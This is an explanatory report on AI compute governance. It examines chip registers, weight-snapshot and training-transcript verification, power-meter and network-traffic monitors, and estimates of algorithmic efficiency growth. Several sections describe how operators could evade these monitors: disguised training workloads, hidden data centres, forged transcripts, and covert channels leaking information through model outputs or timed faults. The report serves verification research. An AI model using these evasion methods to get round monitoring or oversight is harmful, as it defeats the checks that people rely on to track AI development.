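# Can compute monitoring verify an AI lab's capabilities and algorithmic know-how?

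## What compute monitoring measures and what a lab can know

Compute monitoring is any method of finding out how many AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners use them for. "Compute" is the processing that those chips do. Governments, researchers and AI companies are interested in monitoring it because chips and large data centres are physical objects, and because developers have built stronger AI models for more than a decade by using more compute. Someone who can check a rival's compute might therefore hope to infer how advanced the rival's AI is.

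Suppose an inspector correctly establishes that a lab (an organisation that builds AI models) has 20,000 AI chips, and how many operations those chips ran over the past 90 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the most they could have done in that time is 20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The true figure will be lower, since chips sit idle and wait for data. From the chip count and the number of operations, the inspector can conclude something about the lab's models, with a wide margin of error, but very little about the methods it has learned for building the next ones. One lab could have spent the 90 days retraining an old design while another with identical numbers found a better one.

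### Chips, operations and models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long survey by Sastry and colleagues, reserves the term "AI chips" for high-end data-centre processors, which excludes the chips in phones. The usual unit of their work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A lab's chips spend these operations on several sorts of job:

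- Pretraining. A model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes vast amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).
- Post-training. Further training makes the model more useful, often through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.
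- Inference. The trained model runs, either for customers or for the lab's own staff.
- Experiments. Researchers try out ideas, usually in runs far smaller than the one that produces a flagship model.

The mix matters because the same total number of operations could come from one enormous training run, thousands of small experiments, or a busy quarter of chatbot traffic. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, and one by Google that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021. Those figures are old and describe large cloud companies. For a frontier company, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example disclosure in which capabilities research takes 66% of all compute. That number is illustrative, but the split could differ widely between chip owners.

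There is good evidence that more compute has generally meant more capable models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. The processing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so companies made up the difference by spending more, which they would have been unlikely to do without results. Researchers have also measured the relationship directly in scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error in predicting text falls as compute, data and model size grow. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion.

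Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error well, but they forecast its ability at particular tasks much less reliably. They also hold only for a given design and training method, and with a better design, error falls faster as compute increases.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a reference year or method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a lab finds a training method three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^25 FLOP has the effective compute of a run three times that size under the old method, but an inspector still counts 10^25. For that reason, an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, separates algorithmic progress from ordinary cheating. A hidden cluster of chips is a detection problem, whereas better algorithms let a lab get more capability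 from a run it has fully declared.

Chip counts alone would make Chinese labs appear much further behind American ones than they are. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI compute at roughly 16 times China's, and the lag of the best Chinese models at about six and a half months. If compute doubles every six months, a 16-fold gap, or four doublings, would suggest a lag of around two years. This estimate is crude, since a national total is not the size of anyone's training run and the doubling rate is historical. Part of the discrepancy also comes from Chinese labs learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would otherwise trail by 13 to 14 months.

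### Five claims of rising difficulty

"The lab is keeping to the limit" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence. It helps to pull them apart.

1. **Chips:** this many AI chips exist, in these places.
2. **Workloads:** these chips ran these jobs.
3. **Model:** this job produced this model.
4. **Capability:** this model can do these things and cannot do those.
5. **Know-how:** this organisation knows how to do these things and does not know how to do those.

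Counting chips mostly requires access and bookkeeping. It is harder to establish what the chips are running, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever the workload. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for a harmful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for a benign purpose, and differs at most in code and data. To tie a job to a model, a monitor needs a record of which run produced the weights, and Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights to provide it.

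Compute monitoring gives only indirect evidence of capability. Capability here means what a model can do with good prompting, suitable tools and further training, whether or not a given test shows it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour studying compute as a policy tool, call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability and note that cheap changes after training can alter a model's behaviour considerably. An inspector can test a model directly instead of inferring its capability from compute, but only if the lab hands it over.

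Know-how is everything a lab has learned about building models, including methods, code, recipes for preparing data, and the record of what failed. A claim about know-how concerns models that do not exist yet. Suppose a lab keeps a promise not to train anything above a certain size for a year. Meanwhile, its researchers run small, permitted experiments and find a way to train with a third of the compute. All the lower claims pass verification, but when the agreement ends the lab is in a far stronger position than its chip count implies. The experiments used compute, so they left some trace in the logs. A log can show that an experiment took 400 chip-hours, but not what the researchers learned from it, which may fit in a single sentence.

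### Published, secret and tacit know-how

What an inspector could hope to find out about a lab's methods depends on the form in which the lab holds them.

Some know-how is public. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail as late as 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. A verifier can assume that every competent lab has read such papers. Nobody can take this knowledge back. Sastry and colleagues mention the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

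Other know-how is written down but stays inside the company, in code repositories, internal reports and experiment logs. According to Fist and colleagues, this includes much of the best information about what now drives AI progress. An inspector with enough access could read it, but the lab has strong reasons to refuse, because the documents are its most valuable commercial property and are easy to copy. However, Fist and colleagues think that most leading companies in the United States and China probably understand the general technical trends already, and that only some recent breakthroughs give anyone an edge.

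The remainder is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that nobody has fully written down. An experienced researcher may sense early that a training run is going wrong, or pick the one idea in twenty that deserves a large test. Reading all of a lab's documents will not reveal this knowledge, and Sastry and colleagues concede that counting researchers or their citations measures it poorly. As an example of how much human ingenuity can do without unusual hardware, they cite the Transformer, a design that made compute and data go much further in training. Its inventors used about as much of both as others already had. If AI systems take over more of the research, some of the judgement will be stored in their weights, which are easy to copy but hard to interpret.

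Know-how moves between these forms. One engineer's habit can become a line in the code and later a blog post. ChinaTalk lists blog posts, theft by spies and talk at San Francisco house parties among the ways ideas reach Chinese labs. None of these would appear in the compute logs of either the lab that had the idea or the lab that received it.

### A true declaration and a complete one

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which the prover (the party that claims to have kept a rule) states what it has and what it did. The verifier then checks both that the declaration is true, meaning everything in it is as described, and that it is complete, meaning nothing is missing.

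Suppose a lab declares 20,000 chips and opens all their logs. A verifier who samples the logs and finds them accurate has good grounds to believe the declaration is true, but learns nothing about another 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. Shavit's scheme addresses this gap by monitoring the chip supply chain. The verifier establishes that no forbidden run happened partly by accounting for all the runs that did, which works only if the owner cannot understate the number of chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, extends the concern to almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research, including rules that never mention compute. For instance, a lab that promises to delay internal use of a new model could break that promise by running the model on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

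A verifier can at least try to count all the chips, because factories make a finite number of them and their output can be added up. A full count also caps the number of operations the chips could perform, as in the calculation for 20,000 chips above. Know-how is harder to bound. If a lab discloses a training method, a verifier can run it and check whether it performs as claimed. But that test doesn't show whether the lab has disclosed its best method, and no count of anything outside the lab limits what it could be withholding.

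### Why verification became urgent in 2026

These distinctions were fairly academic until people who run AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. In July 2026 a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was published with the signatures of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories said that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

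The signatories asked for the ability to slow automated research, not for an actual slowdown, and they disagreed even about that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who signed although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company with access like an employee's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that the verifiability they provide would help companies set standards together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was necessary. In November, *We Must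 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation.

Amodei also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and Qian starts from this limit in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. To apply it, a government has to know the size of the lead, which consists of capability and know-how. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer.

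The US and Chinese governments are discussing more modest measures. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, ahead of a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. At the summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* notes that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions on China that same week. A mutual limit on development would need far more verification than a warning channel does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and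 other researchers, examines how to turn such goals into claims that someone can check.

### Why compute came first

Arms-control negotiators have faced this difficulty before. War on the Rocks recounts that in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty that followed banned the tests the parties could check and left out underground tests.

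For AI, compute is the obvious thing to check. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it needs a building, a grid connection and permits. Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other ingredients of AI on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How easily outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
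| How easily an owner can keep others from using it | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| How easily someone can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| How few suppliers there are | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but the pattern is hard to dispute. Algorithms and talent, which make up most of a lab's know-how, rate worst on the properties an inspector most needs, since algorithms are hard to detect and talent is hard to measure.

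The small number of suppliers matters most for completeness, because it makes a register of new chips look feasible. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. A register of new chips would miss those already sold. By the time Shavit wrote in 2023, owners had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme requires, and governments may be unable to locate some of them. The concentration of suppliers is also not permanent. The Straits Times reports Bessent's remark that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it builds its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind, but if it catches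 up, an outside verifier will have to count chips from a second supply chain, inside the country whose declarations it wants to check.

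## What inspection of chips and workloads can prove

A verifier can use a register of chips to learn where to look, but not what the chips have been doing. Shavit's 2023 scheme addresses that second problem, and much of the later work repairs or replaces one of its parts. Shavit designed it to detect, within about a month, a large training run that broke an agreed rule. The rule might limit total compute, or it might concern the training data, the method or the finished model's test scores.

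### From a chip's memory to a training run

Suppose a lab trains a model on several thousand chips. The model is too big for one chip's memory, so the lab splits the weights into pieces, called shards, and puts one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards, so at any moment during training, each chip's memory holds a current piece of the model.

Shavit uses the shard, the piece of a model's weights held on a chip, as a fingerprint. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, pauses the chip and copies the shard to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered the data, and saves it where the owner cannot change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but if an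 inspector later asks for the data behind it, only the original shard will match.

A shard on its own is just a long list of numbers, so the lab must also keep a training transcript for each run. This contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the run's settings (hyperparameters), and full copies of the weights saved during training (checkpoints). For every hash that inspectors find on a chip, the lab has to produce a transcript that leads to it. The inspectors then pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and check whether the resulting weights are close to the second checkpoint. They can't expect an exact match, because tiny hardware-level differences make the results of repeated training diverge.

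Labs will not want to show anyone their transcripts, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The lab first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The real data enters the cluster later, where software confirms that it matches the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and checks the transcript against the rules. The verifier learns whether the transcript passed without seeing the data.

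Shavit proposes that a consortium of governments monitor the advanced chip factories, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023, and track each chip to its buyer. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the resulting directory, confirm their serial numbers, read their hashes and check for tampering. A government could probably defeat the firmware on chips it physically controls, but most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so the scheme relies on in-person inspection.

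### How many chips inspectors must draw

Let *f* be the fraction of a lab's chips that ran a forbidden job, and *n* the number of chips that inspectors draw. Each draw misses the job with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that at least one draw catches it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a job used 200 of a lab's 20,000 chips (*f* = 1%) and inspectors examined 300 chips at random (*n* = 300), their chance of discovering the job would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

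A chip can provide evidence against its owner only if it took a snapshot during the job. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average. Over a 30-day job, a chip then has a 95% chance of taking at least one, so the overall chance of detection drops only slightly, to 94%. If the job used the same 200 chips for just three days, the chance of detection would drop to about 54%.

A job of fixed size also gets harder to find as the owner's stock of chips grows, because it occupies a smaller share of them. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a given run within 30 days, if the owner has Nvidia H100 chips:

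| Size of the run | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the lab could have stopped there, so a run that only just exceeds the limit will probably escape detection.

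Inspecting enough chips to detect large training runs looks manageable. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP across a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But sampling chips is close to useless for detecting the much smaller experiments in which labs discover better methods. An experiment of 10^21 FLOP would keep one H100 busy for about 12 days. If that chip were one of 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 90,000 to have a 90% chance of including it in their sample.

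### What the scheme takes for granted

The formula works only if every chip is in the pool. If the forbidden job ran on undeclared chips, *f* is zero for the chips that inspectors can draw.

Shavit acknowledges other gaps. Firmware cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. The guarantee would then cover only chips the owner agrees to have monitored. The owner's incentives also make the transcript hard to trust. A lab that broke the rules knows its model's true history and might spend more than the original training cost to fabricate an innocent one. When Shavit wrote, nobody had a method that provably ruled this out.

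Two measures would make forgery harder. A lab could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger wouldn't know what to prepare for.

### Proving what data made a model

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) sought a protocol by which a lab can convince a verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular model. The lab hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and the series of checkpoints. The transcript could be forged, but re-running everything to check it would take as much compute as the original training. The verifier therefore needs tests that take less compute, and can re-run only the segments that look suspicious.

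Their main test exploits a quirk of training. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then slowly fades. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers measure

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average error on held-out text − error on *d*.

If the transcript is genuine, memorisation of each batch of data should peak at the checkpoint saved right after that batch, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show.

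A forger might instead design innocent-looking data that would produce the weights the lab already has. To prevent this, the protocol derives both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single item changes both, so the memorisation pattern no longer matches the data order.

The researchers tried these tests on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs. The tests detected transcripts that spliced two runs together, included invented checkpoints, or listed more data than the model had seen. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, though it weakened towards the end of training.

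Undisclosed extra data is harder to catch because a verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised a passage the verifier has never seen. In the experiments, extra data in one segment caused a visible jump in the weights, and re-running that segment confirmed it. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, as would small direct edits to the weights.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training and the lab can't commit to that data in advance. This leaves a serious gap in post-training. Unlike Shavit's trusted cluster, the protocol as tested lets the verifier see everything and relies on the verifier to keep it secret.

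### Three layers of hardware

By 2025, researchers were planning for several independent checks in place of one chain that a single flaw could break. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three depend on people, such as whistleblowers, and the other three on hardware:

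| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip's own record of its software and activity | A signed statement of what the chip ran | The verifier must trust the chip and its maker |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | A check that the traffic fits the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
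| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | An estimate of total work, to compare with the sum of declared jobs | Checking the jobs themselves takes a separate trusted cluster |

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. But they warn that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably evade all three hardware layers.

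Part of the first layer is already on sale. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts a job while it runs and lets others verify which software the chip has loaded. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, current versions are typically unsuitable for the largest models and offer limited protection against an attacker who has physical possession of the chip.

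Participants at the same meeting discussed zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. These proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the original computation, although the gap is closing. Much of the discussion was about proving which model is answering users. The organisers listed evidence about training, such as how much compute a run used, as a direction for future research.

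Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, were the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but they are designed for debugging and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A programme that began today might therefore put them into wide use in the early 2030s.

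### Reading the workload from electricity

Sensors outside the chip could be ready sooner, because a verifier can attach them to existing equipment and doesn't have to trust what the owner's software reports. In April 2026, Ansari cited classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-usage data, but only in data centres whose operators were cooperating. Researchers have since begun to test what happens when operators try to hide what they are running.

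*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a verifier could learn from a single power meter on a whole facility. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's detection method tracks this rhythm as it drifts when parts slow down or heat up. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without training.

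They then simulated eight ways of disguising training. Only one worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. The results are promising, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre. Because the method recognises training by its rhythm, other jobs with a similar cycle also set it off.

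A different approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests matching a chip's activity against a list of approved signatures, such as the signature of running a particular model on a particular number of chips. The signature would look much the same whether the model was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. This protects the lab's secrets but also keeps the verifier from learning anything about the content of the work.

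Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea by clamping a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of work. The detector learned only from idle time and from a model serving users. It then flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. In a day-long test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson cites two earlier studies from 2026 whose classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate on undisguised work, but whose accuracy was as low as 43% against some disguises they had not been trained on.

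One false alarm in nine hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals before acting on any of them. The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million weights, and operators who did not adapt to the detector. The monitor's reliability depends heavily on the initial recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave some of that work out, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice the omission. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm.

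Power signals are therefore best for distinguishing broad kinds of work, such as training and serving users. They reveal little about what a lab is training or how, so they help little when the lab is allowed to train.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A verifier could also record the data entering and leaving a data centre without looking inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the lab keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the lab must supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that a declared job produced it.

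Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls. Optical splitters passively copy the light in the fibre, so each side can watch what the device sends but cannot alter it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to smuggle out a message.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If the lab misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance of catching it, however much traffic there is. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to carry out a challenge confidentially: the lab can repeat the computation inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside one the lab controls, or the lab can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The better an approved computation predicts the recorded output, the less room there is in that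 output for hidden results.

Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The rest of the system is also at an early stage. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines how the hashes, stored data and random challenges would work together, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents the architecture as a first draft for critics to attack on paper.

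The largest known leak is through the model's answers, because slight randomness in how chips compute them makes it possible to hide information in them. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case at 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak. An operator could still fake hardware failures and use their timing as a signal, but the researchers estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

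At that rate, stealing a model would take millions of years. But 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of text, enough for a short sentence such as "the second data mix works better at every size". A system that stops models from leaving a building may therefore still let findings out. In most cases the lab wouldn't need a hidden channel, since it can share the results of a declared experiment openly.

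### Chips outside the pool

All of these methods examine chips that the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and sorts their measures by three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The proposals focus mostly on the first task. The paper concludes that finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail as violations require less compute.

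Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, but that about a million would stay unaccounted for.

Larger hidden sites are easier to detect. A facility with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A facility a tenth as large has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that even a site with 10,000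 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin because it comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. Proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could reach the lower limit in about a month. Even 10,000 H100s running at top speed would need more than three years to reach the higher one. As algorithms improve, agreements come under pressure to set lower limits.

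An operator can also spread training over several small sites, each of which may be too small for a satellite to pick out. Ansari notes that workload classifiers lose accuracy when a job runs across several providers. Shavit suggests sampling declared chips as if they all had one owner, so that the contributors' small shares add up to a detectable total. This takes many more inspections, and it doesn't help if the sites are undeclared.

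An operator may also declare its chips but misreport their work, for example by saying that chips used for training are serving users. The verifier has a better chance of detecting this, because a false report has to be consistent with the chips themselves, their power use, their traffic and sampled re-runs.

### What a perfect system would certify

If researchers solve all these engineering problems, a verifier could establish the first three of the five claims for declared compute: that these chips exist, that they ran these jobs, and that these jobs produced these models. The verifier would also know which weights to test for capability.

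A verifier with the training transcripts would also have a record of the lab's methods, though only those the lab had used. If a lab finds a better way to order its training data and applies it in a declared run, the transcript contains the full order, so anyone who reads it can copy the method, even without understanding why it works or which alternatives failed. The transcripts can expose experiments too. A shard doesn't show how big a run it came from, so Shavit's scheme requires transcripts for every job that a sampled chip worked on, however small. Keeping the transcripts inside a trusted cluster protects the lab, but then the verifier learns only the answers to questions that both sides agreed to ask. It can check that a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, for example, but can't search the transcript for techniques that nobody thought to ask about.

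An idea that the lab has not yet run leaves no trace in its snapshots, transcripts, power readings or traffic hashes. If an engineer works out on paper how to halve the cost of next year's model, the first evidence will appear when someone tries it, perhaps in a 12-day experiment on one chip out of 100,000.

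## From a verified amount of compute to what a model can do

When that engineer's idea goes into the next flagship run, the model will be better, but an inspector will count the same number of operations as before. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute, and monitoring measures only physical compute. To judge what a model can do, a verifier also has to estimate algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of how fast it grows range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

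### A cap that holds for two years

Suppose an agreement limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP for two years, and the verifier confirms that every lab complied. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap will have 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute at the end of the agreement as at the start, although the inspector will measure 10^26 FLOP both times. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, the gain is 36-fold, and at 16-fold to 60-fold a year it is 256-fold to 3,600-fold.

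Efficiency growth also shrinks the training run a lab needs to match an older model. The table shows both effects after two years, and how long the smaller run would take on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute of a run at the cap | Compute to match a model from the day of signing | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
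| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 12 weeks |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours |

On the day of signing, those 1,000 chips would have needed almost eight years. A site of that size is also hard to find from above.

*The Closing Window* (2026) uses the same range of 3-fold to 60-fold and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, limits based on compute would probably stop working altogether.

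A compute cap still slows progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year from better hardware, more spending and better algorithms combined. A fixed limit on each run removes the first two sources of growth and leaves the third. The remaining growth depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers have estimated in quite different ways.

### How researchers estimate efficiency growth

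The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected the size, amount of training data and error in predicting standard texts for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a scaling law with an adjustment for the date, so that a weight or a token could count for more in a later model than in an earlier one. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, which later writers round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

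The data behind this figure end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, but the figure is still used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools it with three other estimates, one of which finds that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues were wary of projecting the trend too far. It implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, which is larger than any gain they directly observed.

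Many newer models differ more in how well they reason than in how well they predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore replaced prediction error with a capability score. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, and assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how steeply scores rise with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Progress in methods shows up as a rise in *b* over time.

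To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. Only three families had enough public data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The result depends heavily on those twelve models. The estimated improvement is 4-fold a year using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone, and the confidence intervals across the three families range from no improvement to 50-fold.

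The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper doesn't use a scaling law. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then draws a line through them. The slope is the rate of progress at that score. The median slope across a range of scores is 16-fold a year, while an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold.

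Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the method is sensitive to odd models. The line behind the 30,000-fold estimate starts with xAI's Grok 3, a very large run. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The post's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

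### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) left out post-training, which has since produced some of the largest gains. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper includes some of those gains but excludes distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. MIRI includes distilled models, arguing that labs will in practice use existing models to build cheaper ones.

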